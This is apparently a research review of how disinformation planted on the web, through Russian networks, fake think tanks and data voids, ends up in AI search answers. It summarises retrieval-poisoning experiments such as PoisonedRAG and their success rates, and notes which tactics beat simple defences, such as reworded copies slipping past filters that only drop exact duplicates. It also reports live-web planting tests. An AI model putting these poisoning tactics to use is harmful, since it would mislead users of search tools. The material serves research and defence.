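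DFRLab found the same biographical material in several languages and took this as a sign of coordination, but volunteers who translate a Wikipedia article usually keep its footnotes, which would produce the same pattern. In a more suspicious case, VIGINUM noticed that one user had added links to two pravda-fr.com articles to a French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, a day after the page was created. Nothing shows that this user worked for the network. The story may be just as likely to spread either way, since a link added by an honest volunteer carries as much weight as one added by an operator.

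### The Social Design Agency files

The case that Pravda is aimed at machines rests on inference, but there are leaked documents from another Russian operator. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg in June 2026, describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include proposals for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks in several countries, meant to capture search traffic and influence chatbots.

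Most of the files have no SDA logo, so somebody could have forged them. European officials and researchers judged them genuine, partly because they resemble SDA documents that came out in 2024. Bloomberg also checked old internet address records for 42 websites in the screenshots. All 42 had existed, nearly all at one Russian address that is also in the files, which would have been hard for a forger to arrange.

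The plan for Armenia was to clone Wikipedia, optimise the copy for search engines, and add Russia-friendly material to the most-read pages. It also called for inventing crimes by a leading politician and hosting the site in Turkey to hide the Russian connection. Baker and Bengani found three sites of this type, all registered in January 2026 and hosted at the same address. The host for one of them had an office in Turkey, and websites run by an SDA partner credited images to it. This ties the sites to the SDA fairly well, although the leaked proposal is dated 14 April, three months after they were registered. The hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election, which Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the target of several false stories, won easily.

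The proposal promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so the SDA wanted human readers in Armenia as well. AI is more prominent in the plan for Germany, dated 15 January, according to which 200,000 web pages already existed. The plan set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. At that rate, the staff would need more than 160 years to edit every page. Presumably most pages were to remain harmless copies, which would make the site look like a real encyclopedia and the few altered articles harder to spot. An outside company can't retrain ChatGPT or Gemini, so "train" may mean getting their crawlers to collect the edited pages, or just pasting articles into chatbots and reporting the job as done.

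Such clones don't have to last long to spread a planted story about a candidate, because the story only needs to be findable for the few weeks before a vote. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that the clones could last, because nobody keeps them up to date. That is a good reason to expect them to fail as encyclopedias.

The fake Russian think tanks follow the same logic. One, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrote a paper presented at a French institute so that it concluded, as the original had not, that Europe was in political and economic crisis. In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Gault (2026) reported that an Israel-funded think tank was also publishing AI-written essays so that chatbots would pick them up. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*,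 Orr Bueno (2026) identifies it as the Hanover Institute for Public Policy and writes that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created it, and that it published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week. Marketing firms sell ordinary brands a similar service, called generative engine optimisation.

The SDA is a contractor and has to justify its fees, so its claims of success deserve some suspicion. It claimed 86 million views for an invented story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother two flats in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. Its own paid "project contractors" accounted for 10 million of them, and the total also includes people who scrolled past the post or laughed at it. The AI targets that Baker and Bengani describe all measure work done, such as articles edited and platforms "trained", rather than what chatbots said afterwards, which the SDA could have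 checked in a few minutes by asking one.

Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official whom Baker and Bengani interviewed, thought English-language chatbots might be able to guard against this kind of material. She was more worried about smaller languages, for which AI companies may have too few specialists to recognise a manipulative source.

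## Data voids: what happens when reliable pages are missing

Smaller languages also have fewer web pages, so a search in one of them may find little that contradicts a planted story. The same can happen in English on a subject that few people have written about. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, named this a "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

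One of Golebiewski and boyd's examples was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. They thought anyone could get a new site onto that first page with a little search engine optimisation. Very few people would look further, since less than 3% of Bing queries led to a second page. AI search tools are similarly limited to the top results.

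### Five types of void

The 2018 paper listed three types of void. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) expanded the list to five in a longer report with the same title, and *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) gave an example of each.

- *Breaking news.* Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had tied the town and the gunman to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and the claim reached the first page of results. *Newsweek* then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut it off after "Murders".
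- *Strategic new terms.* Manipulators coin a phrase, build pages around it, and then try to get the news media to use it. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school, conspiracy theorists called the victims' families "crisis actors". Strictly, only the meaning was new, because the term already existed for people who play victims in emergency drills.
- *Outdated terms.* Writers often drop a term before the public stops searching for it. Search engines favour fresh pages, so whoever still writes about "social justice warriors" can move up the results.
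- *Fragmented concepts.* Two phrases for one subject can lead to separate sets of pages. Someone who searches for "Vatican pedophiles" may read quite different sources from someone who searches for "Vatican sexual abuse".
- *Problematic queries.* Some questions have a long record of bad results, such as "did the Holocaust happen?" Historians seldom write pages that ask this, whereas deniers do.

The types overlap, so two researchers could easily sort the same query differently. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd counted the phrase as a problematic search term, while EC and colleagues use it as their example of a strategic one. After the murders, news coverage gave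 search engines better pages for the phrase, and white nationalists moved on to "white victims of crimes by blacks". The list is still useful for thinking about how a shortage arises.

### Making a void on purpose

In 2004 a company called DarkBlue held a contest for search optimisers. It announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes for getting a page to the top of Google's results for it. New listings appeared daily. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), the blogger Anil Dash won with a single post that he asked his readers to link to. Fifteen years later his post was still the first result.

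Dash's win is encouraging because one page with a good reputation beat many professionals who were trying to manipulate the results. But he knew the phrase from the start because the organisers had announced it. Someone planting a false story can fill the results before any fact-checker has heard of the phrase.

Companies had long picked unusual names so that a search would lead to their own site. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people she and Golebiewski were watching were instead trying to "create an ecology around the terms", without seeking traffic to a single website or credit for the phrase. This tactic works well on AI search because of source dependence.

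A planter can also invent an event. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. No such instructor existed. Sadeghi writes that, online, the name had previously referred to an obscure nineteenth-century Danish immigrant to the United States. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story as fact.

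Before the claim appeared, Danish newspapers had no reason to report that the instructor was alive, because they had never heard of him. The Danish Defence Command denied the story that month, but in an email to NewsGuard that search tools could not read. Researchers who test AI search by planting invented topics deliberately create the same lack of reliable pages, so their results apply to cases where it is unusually easy to get a false story repeated.

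An AI company can also create a void for its own users if its safety rules stop a chatbot from giving information that exists. Publishing more reliable pages would not help in these cases. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that some voids may be artificial in this way. They cite a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh, which compared how such rules affected political answers from ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing Chat in different languages.

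### Twenty planted pages, with and without competition

Suppose a search passes ten pages to the model. Someone has planted 20 pages about an invented scandal involving a real minister. If the search picks pages at random, the average number of planted pages among the ten is

planted pages passed on = 10 × planted / (planted + reliable)

If 2,000 reliable pages about the minister also exist, a search passes the model an average of 10 × 20 / 2,020, or about 0.1, planted pages. Roughly nine searches in ten pass on none. If there are no reliable pages, all ten pages are planted. The planter does the same work in both cases but gets about a hundred times as many pages to the model in the second.

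Suppose the search puts pages with the exact wording of the query first, since search engines don't rank pages at random. All 20 planted pages name the scandal, but only five of the 2,000 reliable pages do, because the rest are about the minister's policies and career. The ten places now go to pages from this group of 25, so planted pages fill 10 × 20 / 25, or eight, of them.

| How the search ranks pages | Planted pages in the ten, with 2,000 reliable pages | Planted pages in the ten, with no reliable pages |
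|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1 | 10 |
| Exact wording first | 8 | 10 |

A void therefore depends on the query's wording as well as its subject. Few living politicians have had more coverage than Volodymyr Zelensky, but the false stories about his property involve the "My Legacy" superyacht, a Tuscan villa called Tenuta il Palagio, and the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus. Before the stories spread, reliable outlets had no reason to mention these names alongside his. An AI search tool will probably keep these distinctive names when it rewrites a question.

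Deleting planted pages does little good in a void. If a search company removed half of the 20 pages, the other ten would still fill all ten places. Golebiewski and boyd similarly argued against relying on removal, because new malicious pages can easily surface if nothing better replaces the old ones.

Adding a reliable page does more. If no reliable page mentions the scandal and one fact-checker then publishes a debunk in the same words, the debunk has a 48% chance (10 in 21) of reaching the model. With two debunks, the chance that at least one gets through is 71%, and with five it is 94%. Doubling the number of planted pages to 40 cuts the chance for a single debunk to 24%. These figures assume a search engine that treats all matching pages alike. One that gave weight to reputation would probably put the fact-checker near the top, as Google did with Dash.

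### Debunks that come late or in another language

EC and colleagues compared when people searched Google for several stories with when news articles corrected false claims about them. When a faulty app delayed the results of the 2020 Iowa Democratic caucuses, a rumour spread that someone had rigged the vote. Outlets including the *Seattle Times* and MSNBC addressed the rumour slightly before and during the peak in searches. But the *Washington Post* and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa claim about the Sutherland Springs shooting hours or days after searches had died down.

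Smaller outlets, including the *San Antonio Express*, had dealt with the claim much earlier, so some early searchers may have seen a correction. EC and colleagues could not tell whether they had, because Google does not publish its past search results. Breaking news reporters told them that a newsroom may publish something within 20 minutes of a shooting but has to wait for officials to confirm names. There is therefore usually a mixture of good information and rubbish in the first hours, which makes "void" a slightly misleading word.

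Conspiracy theorists had been writing about "crisis actors" since 2012, but few other people noticed the term for years. After the Parkland school shooting in 2018, CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed David Hogg, a student whom conspiracy theorists had accused of being an actor. The interview let Hogg deny it, but it also led large numbers of people to search for "crisis actor". By the next morning mainstream outlets were publishing debunks, and EC and colleagues think that anyone who searched for the term after that would almost certainly have found accurate pages.

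But filling the void around the phrase "crisis actor" did not fix every search for a person accused of being one. Golebiewski and boyd's 2019 report, as quoted by Nieman Lab, found that the top YouTube result for Robbie Parker, whose child died at Sandy Hook, was still a video accusing him of being a crisis actor. A debunk with the general term in its headline may do little to help someone who searches for a name.

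Language creates a similar mismatch, because an English query mostly matches English pages and may share only a few names with a Turkish fact-check. AI tools can sometimes get around this. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told Huo that the only debunk of some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found and summarised it for him. Someone reading English results on Google would probably have missed it. But users can't count on the tool to search in the right language, particularly if nothing in the question suggests which language that is.

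Chatbots can also give unreliable answers in languages with plenty of web pages, such as Russian, Chinese and Spanish. NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages and found that they did worse in these three, according to Sadeghi. She attributes the results to weaker fact-checking, less press freedom and a large volume of state-affiliated news.

### Voids on Google

Many of the early examples of data voids were American, and people noticed them because something had gone badly wrong. In *Google, data voids, and the dynamics of the politics of exclusion*, Norocel and Lewandowski (2023) looked at Germany and Sweden. They proposed a catalogue of queries about migration and used it to look for voids that reflected extreme-right ideas after Europe's humanitarian crisis of 2015. They describe their findings as "tentative contours". Other researchers can rerun the queries, an advantage over collecting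 notorious cases, but queries about one contested subject can't show how common voids are in general.

In a much larger study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts that urged people to look something up. They ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and recorded the first page of results and any warning that Google placed above it. Google had one banner for results that matched a query poorly, another for fast-changing news, and a third for results that "may not have reliable information on this topic".

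About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poor matches. The reliability banner appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first wave, 0.015% of queries in the second, and none in the third.

Robertson and colleagues found little sign that Google had dropped the banner because its results had improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the websites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole period. For queries that had produced the banner in both earlier waves, it fell from 0.627 to 0.619 after the banner was gone. A search about "vril lizards", the mythical parasites of a conspiracy theory, still led to sites that supported the theory.

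The banner was unreliable even while it existed. Of the 301 queries that produced it in October 2023, 154 no longer did five months later. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries about every four hours, and on average 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next search. Queries restricted to a single website never produced one, even when the site was Infowars. Someone who tells followers to search for "deep state" on that site alone can therefore guarantee bad results without triggering a warning.

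The team then trained models to predict Google's warning banner from a query and its results. The best model classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality voids, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000 queries. That is 29 to 58 times as many as Google had flagged. Because the model was trained on Google's erratic warnings, it may reproduce some of their errors, but a simple cut-off on website quality gave a similar range, 0.63% to 0.83%.

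These percentages apply to queries that people on social media had told others to search for, so the share among ordinary searches may be quite different. Most of the queries were in English, and Robertson and colleagues expect that this led them to underestimate the problem. Still, only about 1% of searches in this collection were low-quality voids, but someone planting a story can choose or invent a query that leads to one.

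### What models do in a void

The Google studies measured only retrieval. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has a working paper on whether AI tools repeat what they retrieve. Huo reports that it found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fits the arithmetic above. The model's memory may also contribute, since a subject with few reliable pages online was probably thinly covered in the training data too.

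Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks are in the training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations and collected 2,268 responses, an average of nine for each model and story. Even a single published fact-check could move a model from hedging about a story to rejecting it.

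That is a large effect for one article, but some of it may come from other coverage, because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already spread, and other outlets often deny those too. Fact-checks also reach models through training too slowly to help during an election campaign, when they have to work through live search.

NPR's test with NewsGuard came close to measuring data voids directly. Huo counted a search engine's first page as a failure if the only relevant results repeated the false story uncritically, which is roughly a data void. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did, so at least some chatbots must have challenged a story for which a search engine's first page was a void. They may have searched more widely or recognised the story as typical Russian propaganda. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than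 the search engines, so some of them probably failed even though a reliable page was available.

### When the state controls the press

In a country without a free press, criticism of the government in general may be missing, rather than a page about a particular claim. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) examines how this affects training. A CSMaP summary with the same title describes six connected studies, which begin with China because researchers can trace the content that the state coordinates across its media.

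Models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The comparison between languages would be weak evidence alone, because people who write in Chinese about China might be more favourable for reasons unrelated to censorship, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. But the project also examined the training data and what models had memorised, which makes the state's influence on the text a more convincing explanation.

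Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the process as the "laundering" of state-coordinated media into training data. Unlike planting a story, this doesn't require anyone to be thinking about AI, because a government that controls its newspapers for domestic reasons also shapes the text that developers later collect. The study examines the tone of answers, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false, so the results don't show how often a model would repeat a specific lie.

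### Measuring the void before the test

Data voids explain why chatbots can rebut Moscow's denials about Bucha yet repeat a false story about a dead pilot nobody has heard of, and why 20 pages are sometimes enough to plant such a story. But investigators can apply the concept to almost any failure afterwards, because they can nearly always find a wording of the question for which reliable pages were scarce. When Alyukov and colleagues tested whether data voids or deliberate grooming better explained such failures, they inferred the voids from how narrow their questions were and did not count the reliable pages available.

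Whether the Cargolux story involved a data void depends on the definition. Established news outlets had already run the false report when chatbots repeated it, so there was no void if the term means that no reputable outlet has written about the subject. There might have been one for the first few days if the term means that no accurate page exists. But that definition brings the theory close to the truism that models give wrong answers when all the pages they read are wrong.

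A tester can avoid this by defining a void, and checking for one, before looking at any answers. A first page of search results with nine conspiracy sites and one good fact-check would probably be a void under Robertson and colleagues' cut-off, which uses the average quality of the websites. It would not be a void under Huo's rule, because one relevant page that doesn't repeat the story is enough to rule that out. The check also has to use the AI tool's own search, because its results can differ a lot from Google's.

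## Laboratory experiments with poisoned document collections

When a deployed chatbot repeats a false story, outsiders can rarely tell which pages it read or what else its search could have found. Researchers can control both by building their own search system. They take a fixed collection of documents and a set of questions with known answers, and record how a language model answers. Then they add a few false documents and ask the same questions again. Nothing else has changed apart from some randomness in the model, so they can attribute any change in the answers to the added documents.

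The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = questions that get the attacker's chosen answer / questions targeted

An attack succeeds only if the search retrieves a false document and the model repeats it, so the success rate combines the first two of the four steps. Answers that are wrong in some other way don't count. The rate doesn't measure the other two steps, because these systems usually return an answer without citations and nobody tests how readers respond to it.

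### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. To meet the retrieval condition, the text must be similar enough to the question to be among the few texts that the search passes to the model. To meet the generation condition, it must lead the model to the chosen false answer when it is the only text the model reads. In one of their examples, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the chosen answer is "Tim Cook".

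The researchers targeted 100 questions in each of three document collections and added five false texts per question. The attacker could not see the collection, and could not query the search component or the model. For each question, the search component retrieved the five texts most similar to the question and passed them to the model.

| Collection | Texts | Correct before the attack (PaLM 2) | Success rate with GPT-4 | Range across eight models |
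|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (from Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (from Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 93% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages from Bing) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 92% | 89–96% |

Weaker attacks on Natural Questions show why a planted text needs both to appear in the search results and to state the false answer. Texts that matched the question but contained no false answer filled all the search results, yet the model gave the attacker's chosen answer only 3% of the time. False passages with nothing added to help the search find them filled 48% of the results and succeeded on 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, passages of the same kind filled 99% of the results and succeeded every time. So a false text that is already in the collection may need little or no tuning to succeed.

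The size of the collection, 2.7 million texts, hardly mattered because the five false texts only had to outrank the other texts about the same question. On Natural Questions, they made up 96% of the texts given to the model. When the team repeated the attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million texts, it still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions. The conditions in these experiments are close to those of a data void, and the high success rates mostly show that a model will repeat a claim when nearly all the texts it is given support it.

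The scoring also favored the attacker. A reply counted as a success if it contained the attacker's chosen answer anywhere, so one that mentioned Tim Cook only to rule him out would have counted. This seems to have made little difference. When the team read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences, and none worked well. Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Screening out passages with statistically odd wording failed because GPT-4 had written the false passages, which read as smoothly as the real ones. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because the five false passages were all worded differently.

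The fourth defence was to retrieve more texts. With 50 texts instead of five, the false ones made up only about a tenth of what the model read, but the attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41% of the time. Most of the other 45 texts probably didn't answer the question, so this result doesn't show that the model would follow a few false texts over many true ones.

### Adding correct texts

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using GPT-4o-mini as the main model. To test the effect of the other texts in a collection, they also made two expanded versions of each one, adding a medium or a large number of texts that gave the correct answer.

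The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time on the original Natural Questions collection, 11% with the medium expansion and 3% with the large one. On MS MARCO, the rates were 81%, 30% and 8%. Most searches of the original Natural Questions collection had found only one text with the correct answer, so the false texts had little competition.

The extra texts helped at both steps. With five false texts per question, as in PoisonedRAG, the medium expansion cut the false share of what the model read from 96% to 48%, and the attack's success rate from 62% to 11%. The success rate fell proportionally much more, so the correct texts both displaced false ones and made the model less likely to repeat those that remained. This is good experimental support for publishing debunks in the words people search for, at least for plain factual questions.

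The 62% is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, although false texts made up the same share of the retrieved texts in both studies. The difference must have arisen after retrieval. Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model. Zou and colleagues posted the first version of PoisonedRAG in February 2024, and the models they used were already ageing when the benchmark came out. The two teams also chose different questions and scored the answers differently. GPT-4o-mini still answered 27% of the questions correctly, presumably often from memory, because nearly every text it was given was false.

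Zhang and colleagues then compared ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. All were vulnerable to some degree, but Claude was much more resistant than the rest. The results therefore depend heavily on the model, and a rate measured on one model in one year is a poor guide to other models or years.

Some attacks remained more effective against correct texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that uses only one false text per question, so each text has to be persuasive by itself. In the benchmark, one variant succeeded 88% of the time on the original Natural Questions, 50% after the medium expansion and 20% after the large one. It still succeeded 44% of the time on the largest version of MS MARCO.

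These rates are probably not for a single page. One false text among five retrieved could not produce the benchmark's retrieval scores, so Zhang and colleagues must have added several texts per question for this method too. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, reports successful attacks with a single document. One planted page can therefore be enough, but the rates for five pages don't measure how often it succeeds.

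Most of the seven defences did little against the PoisonedRAG attack. The exception filtered the retrieved texts and changed how the model used them, which cut the attack's success rate on the original Natural Questions from 62% to 5%.

### What the attacker gets for free

In all these experiments, the researchers add the false texts directly to the collection. Liu and colleagues point out that this is more access than an ordinary publisher has. Someone planting a story on the web has to get a page indexed and then get it to appear in real search results, and measuring that takes a different kind of experiment. Zou and colleagues defend their assumption of such access partly by citing an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That is a reasonable defence for a private collection copied from Wikipedia, but it has little bearing on how easily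 a new website gets into ChatGPT's results.

The laboratory search is also simpler than a commercial one. It usually ranks texts only by how similar they are to the question, and ignores links and the site's reputation. Zou and colleagues tested two more advanced systems, one of which scores the retrieved texts for relevance before the model uses them, and the attack succeeded 73% to 87% of the time. A relevance check is a weak defence against planted texts because they are written to be relevant. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering resisted the attack somewhat better, but the attack still succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three sets of questions.

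The experiments also include few competitors to the attacker. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is a partial exception, in which several attackers target the same question, each with a different wrong answer. This may well happen around a war or an election. The paper still leaves out the journalists and fact-checkers who would be writing about the same subject.

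The attacker also knows each question in advance. Commercial tools turn questions into keyword queries before they search. The rewording test in PoisonedRAG suggests that an attacker can succeed without knowing the exact wording, though a reworded question is closer to the original than a handful of keywords is. In the benchmark, attacks worked less well in longer conversations, where the system rewrote each question using what the user had said earlier. Zhang and colleagues think the rewriting made the planted texts harder to find.

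A planted text also has very little effect on questions it wasn't written to target. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions, the search retrieved a false text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. Someone planting a story therefore has to guess roughly what people will ask, which is easiest for a story with distinctive names, like the one about Zelensky's superyacht.

The laboratory questions have established answers, which the model may have learned in training, as those 27% correct answers suggest. This makes the attacker's task harder. A scandal invented last week has no correct version for the model to remember, so the experiments could underestimate how often a model repeats what it reads about that kind of story.

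### Which document the model believes

A deployed AI search tool will often retrieve a planted page alongside others that contradict it. Some researchers therefore skip the search and give a model conflicting documents directly, to see which one it follows. These experiments test only the second step, whether the model repeats the false story.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed language models two paragraphs at a time, one supporting "yes" and one "no", and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph. Most models' answers tended to agree with the paragraphs that matched the question most closely. Small edits that made a paragraph more relevant to the question substantially raised its rate of agreement. Adding scientific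 references or making the tone more neutral left the rate unchanged or lowered it.

Wan and colleagues tested Llama 2, GPT-4 and other models of that generation. They also gave the models little information about the sources, leaving out web addresses and publication dates. The study shows that signs of care in the writing had little effect on those models, but it does not show whether the publisher's name would have affected them.

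In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) labelled every document with its supposed web address. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan. They told the models they tested to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available. The table gives the percentage of failures when the unreliable source was 4chan.

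| Model | 4chan is the only source | Britannica contradicts 4chan | Summary using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

The first two columns show the effect of a data void in a controlled setting. When no other document answered the question, OpenAI's o3 repeated a figure from 4chan nearly every time, despite explicit instructions not to. When *Britannica* gave a different figure, o3 gave *Britannica's* 98.7% of the time. The model could evidently tell the two sources apart, but when it had only the bad one, it used it rather than leave the question unanswered.

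A model can therefore do very well when sources conflict and still be easy to fool with a newly invented story.

The third column is closer to what an AI search tool does. The models summarized both documents, which contained different facts, and a failure means that material from 4chan got into the summary. Nothing contradicted the 4chan fact, so its source was the only reason to leave it out. o3 did badly at this, and worse when the unreliable source was Reddit, with failure rates of 61% to 87%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the fan fiction in its summary.

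Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents. The researchers suggest that the articles were harder for the models to tell apart because both were written like news. If so, models may also have trouble with the fake local newspapers run by Storm-1516, which imitate news style.

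Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on the same articles was 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which counted as a failure. So it seems to have hardly ever chosen the unreliable version.

One possible defense is to have the model rate its sources before answering. *ConflictScore* (2026), which proposes a measure of how models handle conflicting documents, includes a small trial of this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19. But the documents had not been poisoned, so there may have been little for the ratings to fix.

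### One source repeated twice

The sources in the SMeL Test were all famous and widely discussed in models' training data, whereas a planter's site is usually unknown. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented all their sources to study types of source without the reputation of any particular one. They gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables, attributed to different sources, that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. The data contained 7,440 such conflicts.

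The models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above the other two. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues made up these newspapers' names by putting fictional places into common patterns such as "The ... Herald", and the models still gave the newspapers more weight than a person. This preference is reassuring if the label is honest, but a fake newspaper gets the same benefit by choosing a plausible title.

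The preference for institutions was also easy to reverse. The researchers set one government source against social media in three ways:

- Two accounts each supplied a copy of the same table. This moved the models' preference towards social media by an average of 34 percentage points.
- One account supplied the same table twice, which moved it by 30 points.
- Two accounts appeared together above a single copy. The shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.

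In the first two cases, all 13 models ended up choosing the social media version. This was mostly because the text appeared twice, since a second witness without a second copy made little difference. The African official who believed the AIDS story had relied on several different newspapers, whereas one anonymous account that appeared twice could sway these models.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. It reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79% when combined with an instruction to consider credibility.

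A network like Pravda, which publishes the same text on dozens of sites, would benefit from this effect even if nobody had planned it. The effect probably also contributed to PoisonedRAG's success rates, because all five false texts gave the same answer. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing identical copies, an obvious remedy, would be harder in a realistic collection than in theirs. The rewording in PoisonedRAG was enough to get past a filter that removes only exact copies.

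The size of the effect in current products is uncertain. The models in this experiment chose between two answers without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Reasoning models did much better than other models in the SMeL Test when sources conflicted, and they might also notice that two documents are the same. But Schuster and colleagues made both versions equally plausible, as a competent forger would try to do.

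These experiments don't show how dates affect a model's answers. Wan and colleagues removed the dates, and Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest outdated information as a subject for later work. A planted story about an invented event is usually newer than any reliable page on the subject. A model that gives extra weight to recent pages would handle real breaking news better, but would be easier to fool in the days before anyone has published a denial.

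## Planting experiments on the live web

In March and April 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai studied how often claims planted on the real web reach the answers of ten AI search platforms: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity, and the Chinese services DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. Without special access to any of the platforms, they opened accounts on public websites, posted invented claims, and asked the platforms about them every day.

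### Markers

Liu and colleagues marked their posts with names, phrases and numbers that appeared nowhere else, so that they could recognise their own material in an answer. One set of posts described a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" that had supposedly reduced cavitation, the formation of bubbles, in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The source was a white paper from an institute that doesn't exist. The team checked beforehand that neither the platforms nor a web search turned up the markers.

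Markers also work on a subject that people already discuss, because only the marker has to be new. The team used them to define two measures:

cite rate = answers that link to at least one of the team's posts / all answers

marker appearance rate = answers whose text contains at least one marker / all answers

The cite rate is a lower bound on how often tools retrieve a page, since a tool can read a page without linking to it. The marker appearance rate roughly measures how often answers repeat the planted story, but it would presumably also count an answer that quoted the 94.7% figure in order to doubt it.

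### Which sites the platforms cite

To decide where to publish, the team first identified the websites the platforms rely on. They asked each platform 120 questions about products, technology, news and matters of opinion, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, averaging 52 links per question, while Qwen averaged between six and seven.

Twenty sites received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. Some Chinese platforms cited their owners' sites heavily. About a quarter of Doubao's citations went to sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance, 13.5 times those sites' share on the other platforms. Two platforms typically shared only about a third of their top 20 sites, so a page that appears in one platform's answers may never appear in another's.

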